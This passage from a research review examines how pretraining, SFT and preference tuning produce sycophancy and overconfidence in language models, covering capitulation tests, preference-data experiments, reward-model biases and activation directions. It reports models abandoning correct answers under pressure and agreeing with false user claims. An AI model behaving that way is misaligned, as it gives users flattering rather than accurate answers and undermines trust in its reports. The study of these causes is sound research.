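| Probability of Rome | 38% | 88% |
| Answer | New York | Rome |

The remark shifted the tuned model more, but only the base model changed its answer. The tuned model would therefore score as less sycophantic on a benchmark that counted changed answers.

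Real models show a similar pattern. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and the questions, but changed accuracy on MMLU by only a few points. The released models typically gave their chosen option a probability of 0.89 or more, although they got only 57% to 71% of the MMLU questions right. This excess confidence protects a model's answers from good corrections as much as from bad suggestions.

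Every base model tested already responded to claims in the prompt, and more to some speakers than to others. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of sentences, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, to see which had the stronger effect on the model. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same sentence had the stronger effect on both the base model and the released model trained from it. On this evidence, deference to a stated claim begins in pretraining.

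Much of that deference is a reaction to an option being mentioned at all. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it shifted answers at least half as much as a professor's claim did, and sometimes just as much. In base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion had only about one logit more effect than a mention. By release, this difference had grown to between two and four logits in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but it stayed roughly at the base model's level in Llama 3.1 and the Tülu 3 models built on it. The models learned to rank speakers in pretraining, and some post-training recipes made their response to those speakers considerably stronger.

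De Marez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 56 models. They selected questions that each model could answer, offered it the true answer and one plausible wrong one, and tried eight ways of endorsing the wrong one. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, while a user's belief flipped between 17% and 47%, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. Fewer than 1% of answers flipped in control prompts, where the user claimed a status, such as being a professor, but named no answer, so the speaker's status had almost no effect without an endorsement.

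De Marez and colleagues gave the same questions to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The true answer's lead was typically 10.75 logits larger in the tuned versions. The tuned models also moved 2.67 logits further under pressure, but their logits were more spread out, and relative to that spread the researchers found no reliable difference in sensitivity. The share of answers that flipped fell from 23.3% to 16.3% because the tuned models started with a larger lead for the true answer. The reduction was 9.1 points when the pressure came from users' beliefs, 6.3 for appeals to authority and only 0.7 for an offer of money. It was measured on only 87 distinct questions, and in models of 2 billion parameters or fewer, tuning seemed to raise sensitivity as well as confidence.

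These results link overconfidence and sycophancy. If overconfidence keeps a tuned model from giving way, correcting its calibration could make it easier to sway. De Marez and colleagues raise this possibility but have not tested it. A developer who reduces overconfidence would be wise to rerun the sycophancy tests, because neither accuracy nor ECE would show the change.

### Objections to an answer already given

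The results differ when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason or alternative answer. They ranked the questions each model had answered correctly by the size of its lead and divided them into fifths.

Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral were the three base models that gave usable answers in this test. When their correct answers were grouped into fifths by certainty, these models abandoned at most 20% of each fifth, except for Qwen2.5 on its two least certain fifths. They almost never abandoned their most certain answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-certainty answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model at every level of certainty.

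The change had already happened by the end of SFT. In Tülu 3, the capitulation rate was highest at the SFT checkpoint, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose with each stage. These results agree with the benchmark scores in one respect: preference tuning can raise or lower the behaviour, depending on the recipe.

Naming an alternative answer had a large effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly. When the same sentence came after they had answered, they changed 61% to 100% of their answers. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a doubtful one. The released version of Qwen2.5, however, gave up only about a quarter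 of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did, so post-training does not necessarily produce this behavior.

Base models varied more in this version of the test. Mistral's base model kept its firmest answers, while Llama 3.1's gave up about half of its answers regardless of how firm they were. The finding that base models resist capitulation therefore applies mainly to objections that name no alternative answer.

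The tests read a single answer letter after one short exchange, and most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

### Yielding across 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai covered far more of training, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, of which 504 fall within pretraining. The main test uses 240 short moral accounts. One narrator, for instance, put peanuts in cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers plant a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as the assistant's first answer. The user then states an opposing opinion, issues a bare challenge or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives its verdict again. Capitulation is the extra flipping that pressure causes:

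$$S = \text{flip rate after pressure} - \text{flip rate after a neutral remark}$$

In most lineages, models yielded before post-training began, but the timing varied. K2-Horizon 3.7B, an open model, yielded at its earliest public checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, a Swiss open model, *S* for an opposing opinion stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with SFT. In OLMo 3 7B, *S* rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, just as instruction data entered the mix.

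In the OLMo 3 jump, the flip rate rose from about 0.70 to 0.91 after an opposing opinion and fell from 0.46 to about 0.32 after a neutral remark. The model's deference to an opinion stated in the first message, before it had given any verdict, hardly changed over the same steps. This supports the view that deference to an opinion in the prompt and yielding during a conversation develop separately. Capitulation to a bare challenge also appeared later and was smaller, at 0.17 after 4,000 steps.

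OLMo 3's base model had therefore already learned to yield to users in conversation by the end of pretraining. Comparing only this base model with the released chatbot would suggest that the effect came from pretraining as a whole, although it may come from instruction examples that developers added near the end of pretraining. Other parts of the data changed at the same point, so the timing does not prove that the instruction examples caused it.

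Across 29 lineages, *S* changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released model, rising in some lineages and falling in others. For example, Instruct training lowered capitulation in OLMo 3 7B, while Think training, which trains the model to reason at length, raised it.

### The questions on which a model gives way

An average can stay stable while individual results change a lot. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and another company's Hermes 3 start from the same base model. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a flip from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's version.

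Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts where a released model will give in to pressure. They first predicted this from the checkpoint's answers without pressure, which already show which verdicts are unstable. They then added the checkpoint's responses to pressure and measured how much of the remaining error this removed. For opposing opinions on the moral accounts, the base model's responses removed at most 15% of the error, while those of the released model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. Responses from a model post-trained differently from the same base removed at most 44%.

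Post-training thus had a much larger effect than the median change of 0.11 suggests, because it changed which questions a model yields on even where the average barely moved. At least in the lineages with a checkpoint after each stage, SFT produced part of the new pattern and preference tuning produced most of the rest. Five versions of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and in these the base model's responses removed 33% to 94% of the error, so skipping SFT seems to leave more of the original pattern intact.

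Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B to predict the 20% of questions on which the final model would be most sensitive to pressure. Predictions from the DPO checkpoint were 90% correct, compared with 50% for a related model from the same base and 20% for a random choice. This matters for pre-release testing because test results for one chatbot are a poor guide to the weak points of another, even if both were built from the same base model.

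Half the planted verdicts in this study contradict the reference answer, so some flips are corrections. The study therefore measures how easily a model yields to a planted verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

### Four results for one base model

The studies disagree most about capitulation in base models. Llama 3.1 8B is a useful case for working out why, because Yang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Huang and Cai all tested it before post-training.

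| Study | First answer | Objection | Result for the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Its own, correct | Names a wrong answer, often with invented support; half come before the question | 59% of trials ended in a wrong answer |
| Yao and colleagues | Its own, correct | "I think the answer is X" | About half flipped |
| Yao and colleagues | Its own, correct | "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" | At most 20% abandoned in any fifth |
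| Huang and Cai | Planted, true or false | States the opposite opinion | 6 points more flips than after a neutral remark |

The kind of objection explains part of the range. A bare objection gives the model no other answer to switch to, whereas mentioning a specific alternative makes the model more likely to choose it. An invented journal article also looks like evidence, and a model that cannot check the citation has some reason to change its answer. A high SycEval score therefore partly measures how easily a model is misled, as well as its tendency to please users.

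The results also depend on whether the user attacks the model's own answer or a planted one. Models tend to have larger leads on questions they answered correctly by themselves, while they may never have favoured a planted verdict. Only Huang and Cai subtract the flips that happen without pressure, so the other two studies' figures include some flips that would have happened anyway. The last result in the table also comes from a different task, judging factual claims true or false, and it rises from 6 to 13 points when the researchers wrap the conversation in a chat template.

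The three studies also treated malformed replies differently. Yao and colleagues counted only replies that still gave an option letter. Huang and Cai compared the probabilities of the two verdict words, so they always got a result, even when the model would have written something else. Yang and colleagues cut off any text after the model started inventing a new question, and never counted an off-topic reply as a flip. A base model that often goes off topic could therefore score lower on their benchmark for reasons unrelated to its resistance.

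These choices can even reverse the apparent effect of post-training. Between Llama 3.1 8B and the finished Tülu 3 8B, the SycEval score fell from 59.0% to 45.7%, but capitulation in Huang and Cai's factual test doubled from 6 to 12 points. In the SycEval test, only the base model's prompt ended in "Revised Answer:", whereas Huang and Cai used the same plain-text format for both models. Their comparison is therefore cleaner, although it covers a narrower task.

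Results from other studies also vary. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped their answers about half the time when simply challenged, and Gupta and colleagues, whose base models "barely cave" to cues in the prompt. Smaller models may hold their answers less firmly, which would fit the larger losses among Qwen2.5's loosely held answers. Blank and colleagues report that capitulation grew mostly at the preference stage, which differs from the Tülu 3 results.

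The evidence is more consistent when these tests are considered separately. All three 2026 studies found base models that follow a claim or opinion in the prompt. Most of the base models tested show only a weak tendency to give in to a bare objection, but this tends to grow after training on instructions, whether developers call that phase mid-training or SFT. The best stage-by-stage evidence on validation and other social sycophancy is still the ELEPHANT scores from three small models, where SFT produced most of the rise.

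### Text from older chatbots

These comparisons attribute a behaviour to the stage in which it appears, but the behaviour may have an earlier source outside the model's own training. Yang and colleagues point out that commercial models generated a sizable part of the SFT data in the pipelines they tested. Those models had already been through preference tuning.

Suppose that raters' choices taught an older chatbot to agree with false claims in 40% of its responses. A developer then uses those responses as SFT examples for a new model, which also learns to agree about 40% of the time. If the new model's own preference tuning leaves the rate unchanged, a comparison of checkpoints will attribute the whole increase to SFT. This correctly identifies the data that the developer would need to replace, but it doesn't show that the behaviour in those data came from raters' preferences, which were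 used to train the older chatbot.

Pretraining text can carry the same influence because people have posted many chatbot conversations online since late 2022. The instruction examples that developers add in mid-training can also carry it. A recent base model that behaves like an agreeable assistant may have learned this from actual assistants.

Text from older chatbots cannot be the whole explanation. The base models that Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the large ones already tended to adopt the user's opinion. They could have learned this from online conversations, where people often share views. Instruction-style text does not always have a strong effect either, since Apertus had some in its pretraining data but gave in to users only a little until SFT.

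Nobody has measured how much of the behaviour came from older chatbots. Yang and colleagues made a start by using their activation measure to score a set of human preference data, which scored lower than the SFT data in all three pipelines. A more direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with responses from people and the other with responses from a preference-tuned chatbot, and compare their sycophancy before any preference tuning. The base model would have to be pretrained on text written before late 2022 to rule out chatbot influence at that stage too.

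## Experiments that change the preference data or the reward

Capitulation rose at OLMo 3's DPO stage and fell at Tülu 3's. Comparing their checkpoints cannot explain why, because the two pipelines differ in base model, SFT data, preference data and settings. Training twice from the same SFT checkpoint and deliberately changing only one factor, such as which model wrote the preferred responses, removes most of these differences. That change may still introduce others, since responses from another model will also differ in quality, length and style.

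### What raters and reward models favoured

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, suggested in 2021 that training on human approval could teach models to please their raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta deferred to users in four kinds of task, then looked for evidence of a cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that human raters preferred a response, holding the other features equal.

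No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. A 56% preference for agreement is mild. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with a tilt strength of 1, it would raise agreement with a false claim from 20% of responses to about 24%.

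The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 favored agreement more strongly in one test. Sharma and colleagues gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive response that agreed with the user and two kinds of correction. It preferred the agreeing response to a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the agreeing response was better written: it was the best of 4,096 samples, while the bare correction gave no details. The model usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

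Using this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-*N* selection from an earlier Claude model reduced both deference on factual questions and repetition of users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repetition of these mistakes and biased feedback on users' work both increased. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contribute too. They claim that human preferences are part of the cause. This claim is more modest than the one in many later summaries of the paper.

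Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the audit with three datasets and a grader that also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Equally agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
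|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, comes from cases in which the user was right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its gap was especially large when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Its voters rate replies to their own messages, so this result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, and an audit of labels can't show what a model would learn from them.

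In their training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write the paired grading instructions for their 20 selected values. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, but for "social harmony" Claude Opus wrote that the judge should reward responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge's instructions stressed the value, 36.9% when they stressed its opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two conditions grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and about 3 at the end, so longer training might have widened it further. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were in the opposite direction. A well-meant instruction to the judge can therefore increase sycophancy, but the effect was small even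 with values selected to produce it.

### Preference pairs with no visible flattery

Preference data with no apparent flattery had a much larger effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave up correct answers on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed, without naming another answer. OLMo 3 7B gave up 12% of its correct answers after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RLVR.

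OLMo 3's preference data has two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. For one part, the developers used Qwen3-32B to write every preferred response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write every rejected one, without judging individual responses. Their theory was that a student model can learn from the difference in quality. For the other part, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models. Blank and colleagues retrained the model from the same SFT checkpoint on each part separately, and then on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed. They ran a second test in which the user named a specific wrong option.

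| OLMo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned, no alternative named | Correct answers abandoned, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| DPO on Qwen pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO on Qwen pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| More SFT, on the preferred responses | 21.3% | 98.2% |

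(The paper's main text gives 35% for the run on Qwen pairs, where its full results give 38.1%.)

Reversing the labels left the prompts and the set of responses unchanged, so the difference between 38.1% and 0.6% is strong evidence that the direction of the preference matters. But the reversed model is a poor chatbot. Its accuracy on all of MMLU was 39%, compared with 58% for the model trained on the original labels, and it gave no readable option letter on a fifth of the questions. It also still deferred to the user in 82% of cases when the user named a wrong answer.

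SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other training methods that contrast good responses with bad ones produced rates of 32% to 45%, all at least as high as official DPO's. The ranking of these six is unreliable because some of the resulting models often failed to give a readable second answer. The results suggest that the rise comes mainly from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, and to a lesser extent from the preferred responses alone.

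### What the student learns from two teachers

If model *C* writes every preferred response and model *R* writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where the two probabilities are each teacher's chance of producing response *y*. A response earns a high reward if it is typical of *C* and untypical of *R*. DPO therefore moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the two teachers, which may include habits that the training prompts never bring out. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers under pressure and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20.

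Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by generating new responses with nine teacher models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and training 15 new students. They predicted each student's capitulation rate from the logarithm of the ratio between its teachers' rates. This log ratio explained 76% of the variance among the students.

Model size is a rival explanation, since the more sycophantic teacher was usually also the larger one. The paper's full results list 16 runs in which both teachers came from one family, and only four can distinguish between the two explanations. In OLMo 2, the 7-billion-parameter model gave way more often than the 32-billion one. Preferring the smaller model's responses raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger one's left it at 11.9%, which fits the sycophancy explanation. In Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model gave way slightly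 more often than the 14-billion one, at 6.7% against 5.3%. But preferring the larger, less sycophantic teacher raised the student's rate to 24.5%, and preferring the smaller one lowered it to 6.6%. Some other difference between large and small models must therefore also contribute.

Blank and colleagues found almost no sycophantic examples to remove from the official dataset. Only 4% of the dataset consists of conversations with more than one turn. Out of about 260,000 pairs, they found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not give in during any of them. A model acting as judge classified 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a position the user had taken. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

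These counts are hard to reconcile with the covariance theorem, since responses that agreed with the user mostly lost when the user was wrong. But in real training, habits can spread between prompts, so a change in style learned on ordinary requests could carry over to conversations in which a user objects. Blank and colleagues have not identified which features would cause this.

Automated filtering also failed. The researchers compared the network's internal activity before and after DPO to find the pairs that pushed it most towards capitulation. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs that this method scored highest had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing even 60,000 had little effect on capitulation. Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs helps to explain why. The capitulation rate was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, which is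 close to the rate with the full official dataset. If the signal is spread that thinly and evenly across the pairs, a developer would have to discard most of them to weaken it.

### Why Tülu 3 improved and another benchmark hardly moved

In the same test, Tülu 3 8B abandoned 11.4% of its correct answers after SFT and 7.0% after DPO. Its developers had GPT judge responses from a pool of models, so no single large model wrote all the preferred ones. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and preference prompts but used Qwen3-32B's responses as the preferred ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the share of correct answers abandoned from 11.4% to 27.0%, and DPO on OLMo 3's entire preference dataset raised it to 28.6%.

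The decline at Tülu 3's DPO stage therefore came from its preference data, not from resistance in its earlier training. It is less clear why the original data lowered the rate. GPT-judged pairs still raised capitulation in OLMo 3, though by less than the Qwen pairs did. Tülu 3's developers did not record which model wrote each response, so nobody can check whether its preferred responses came from less sycophantic teachers.

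Yang and colleagues found that SycEval scores for the same OLMo 3 checkpoints rose only slightly at the DPO stage, but SycEval's objections all argue for a particular wrong answer. When Blank and colleagues named a wrong option, the SFT checkpoint already gave way in 97.5% of cases, so DPO could barely increase the rate. In the same form of the test, Tülu 3 capitulated in 59.7% of cases after DPO on the Qwen pairs and 61.2% after the official DPO, so the swapped data also had little effect.

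This probably explains most of the disagreement, although SycEval also uses open-ended questions and its score was well below 100%. If so, DPO made OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon an answer when the user merely doubted it, but hardly changed how it responded when the user proposed a different one. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that preference tuning adds little sycophancy would hold for the objections they tested, but not for every kind.

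All the student models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown. But the experiments show that preference tuning can more than double capitulation without anyone intending it.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Reward models can also favour confidence for its own sake. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested this using pairs of better and worse responses from a standard test of reward models. It compared two copies of each response that differed only in an added line such as "Confidence: 9", with a score of 7 to 10 on one copy and 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. This is direct evidence of a bias towards stated confidence, but the experiment tested an explicit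 number, not an assertive tone.

The paper also compares two SFT models with their preference-tuned versions. On common-sense questions, the tuned models' stated confidence was concentrated near the top of the scale, while the SFT models' was more spread out. To connect this to the reward, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and varied the prompts and the reward. The table shows ECE (of stated confidence) and accuracy averaged over six test sets, calculated from the paper's results for direct answers. Arena-Hard is a separate test of helpfulness on difficult technical requests.

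| Llama 3 8B | ECE | Accuracy | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.43 | 51% | 10.0 |
| PPO, no questions about confidence | 0.41 | 54% | 14.6 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 54% | 13.4 |
| The same prompts, corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.37 | 54% | 14.1 |
| Reward adjusted during training (PPO-C) | 0.33 | 54% | 13.7 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same training prompts and differ only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.37. Contrary to the paper's summary, ordinary PPO did not make calibration worse on average. Its training prompts never asked for a confidence figure, so the reward model had none to reward, and the gain in accuracy also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The bias in the reward therefore seems to do most harm when the training prompts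 ask the model to state its confidence.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, a different feature of preference tuning. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, a collapsed model produces A almost every time. The paper argues that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Collapse comes from how training turns preferences into probabilities, so overconfidence could arise even if raters and reward models didn't favor confident wording. This explanation is compatible with a biased reward, which would mainly affect stated confidence, while preference collapse would mainly affect token probabilities.

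### Training a model to agree or to be warm

If preference tuning can produce both faults, one might cause the other. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to agree with wrong answers damages its calibration on ordinary questions. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, 0.2 for hedging and -1 for contradicting it. A control model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 correctly answered trivia questions. Sahoo then measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions.

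ECE was 0.097 in the original model, 0.099 in the control and 0.103 in the model trained for agreement. The last model's ECE did not differ significantly from the original's (*p* = 0.38) or the control's (*p* = 0.41), so the experiment did not show the "collapse" in the paper's title, but it doesn't rule out an effect either. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that 750 training steps may have been too few to overcome this tendency.

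The reward also gave up to half a point for words that express certainty, so even a clear rise in ECE could have come from training the model to sound certain rather than to agree. A better test would use two separate rewards, one for agreement and one for confident wording, and report the change in each behaviour as well as in calibration.

Developers are more likely to reward a pleasant manner than agreement with wrong answers, because companies may want a warm chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who showed in *Nature* that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. This fits the results for grading instructions, where supportiveness produced the largest gap of the 20 values, at 6 points. In both cases, training for a desirable manner also changed how the model handled users' mistakes.

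### Repairs to the reward and their costs

The two corrected rewards in the Llama experiment work differently. For PPO-M, the researchers further trained the reward model on copies of good and bad responses with random confidence figures attached, so that it learned to prefer high confidence on the good ones and low confidence on the bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence figure, scores the remaining response and then adjusts the score:

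$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score without the confidence figure, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to the reward if a response scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores one point below.

Neither method needs correct answers, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. Helpfulness fell slightly, by 0.5 points on Arena-Hard for PPO-M and 0.9 for PPO-C. PPO-M also requires an extra round of reward-model training. The remaining error, 0.33 to 0.37, is large. Both methods also use preference judgments as a stand-in for correctness. If a reward model scores flattering agreement above average, PPO-C will reward the chatbot for stating that agreement with high confidence. The researchers did not test for sycophancy, so a developer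 who uses either method should measure it separately.

Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input reduces sycophancy without retraining, but much of the problem remains. Sharma and colleagues placed such a request, written as if from the user, at the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. Best-of-*N* selection with this modified reward model produced less sycophantic responses than selection with the unmodified one. In a harder test, they drew 4,096 responses from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful one. The modified reward model did only somewhat better.

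Blank and colleagues recommend building preference data from preferred and rejected responses whose source models are similarly sycophantic. In practice, this means having a judge choose between responses from a large pool of models. In OLMo 3, the GPT-judged pairs produced a capitulation rate 17 points lower than the Qwen pairs did, with almost the same accuracy on MMLU (57.2% against 57.7%). However, the developer has to pay for the judging, and the capitulation rate was still 9 points higher than the SFT checkpoint's. Reversing the preference labels removes more of the sycophantic behaviour but damages the model too much to be practical.

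Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, replace human preferences with a score from survey research called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The model answers each true-or-false question many times and, with each answer, predicts what share of its other responses will agree. One part of the reward depends on how common an answer is compared with the group's predictions:

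$$I_k = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where *x̄*<sub>k</sub> is the share of responses that gave answer *k* and *ȳ*<sub>k</sub> is an average of the shares they predicted. Suppose a user insists that a true statement is false. If 40% of the responses still say "true" when the average prediction was 30%, each of them earns 0.29. The other 60% say "false", and if the average prediction for that answer was 70%, each loses 0.15. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions. The method assumes that a response based on the model's own belief will expect that belief to be more common than other responses expect, so honest answers should tend to beat the group's prediction.

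On a true-or-false benchmark, the model changed its answer under pressure 23% of the time before this training and 4% after it. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues found that the training worked about as well as the synthetic-data SFT of Wei and colleagues, which requires correct answers for training. It takes considerably more computing power, however. The reward also favours answers that match the model's beliefs, true or not, so it gives the model no incentive to correct a misconception it shares with the user.

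## Evidence from inside the network

The studies described so far judge a model by its answers, but researchers can also examine what the network computes while producing them. For every token it processes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. If activations differ consistently between agreeing and disagreeing answers, researchers can measure the difference, alter it, and look for it at earlier stages of training.

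### A direction for agreement

Yang and colleagues searched for such a difference in the final versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran each of 450 questions from the opinion benchmark twice, once ending in the answer letter that agrees with the user and once in the other letter. The two texts differ only in that letter, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what is specific to the question. The average difference is the sycophancy direction:

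$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\mathbf{a}(p_i, c_i^{+}) - \mathbf{a}(p_i, c_i^{-})\bigr]$$

Here **a**(*p*, *c*) is the activation at answer letter *c* after prompt *p*, and *c*<sup>+</sup> is the agreeing letter. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and two prompts gave differences of (2, 5) and (4, 3). The average is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives a direction of (0.6, 0.8).

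A difference in averages doesn't prove that the network uses that difference. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues steered each model on 20 open-ended prompts containing plausible but mistaken beliefs, and another model rated the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

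| Sycophancy rating | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, the direction clearly affects behaviour. The direction used for OLMo 3 has weaker support than those in the other two models. Steering towards sycophancy raised the rating by only 0.8 points, with a standard error of 3.4, although steering away lowered it by 11. Yang and colleagues suggest that their rule for choosing a network layer excluded a better one, since steering two network layers later had a larger effect.

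### Scoring the training data

The same direction can be used to score training examples. The researchers ran each example through the model, averaged its activations, subtracted the average over all the training data (**μ**), and measured how far the result pointed along the direction:

$$s(x) = (\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

In the two-number example, a text whose activations exceed the average by (1, −0.5) scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

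| | Average score, SFT data | Average score, preference data | SFT examples seen per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

Preference data scored higher than SFT data only in OLMo 3, and the models saw far more SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each pipeline were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that most exposure to sycophancy happens during SFT, but they caution that a high score only suggests, and does not prove, that a dataset caused the behaviour.

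That caution is justified because multiplying scores by volume assumes that every example pushes the model in proportion to its score. Pretraining text scored below average and is vastly larger than the other datasets, so if that were true, base models should have been reluctant to agree. Yet all three sided with the user on more than 70% of opinion questions. The calculation also leaves out the contrast within each preference pair, which DPO learns from. Preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three pipelines, so a preference dataset with a modest average score could still push a model towards agreement.

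The score may also partly measure tone. The top datasets tended to contain personas, named individuals and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring were drier and more factual. Blank and colleagues also used internal activity to choose which preference pairs to delete, but deleting them had little effect on capitulation. The scores support the behavioural evidence that SFT matters, but they are weaker evidence than retraining.

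### A direction that forms early in pretraining

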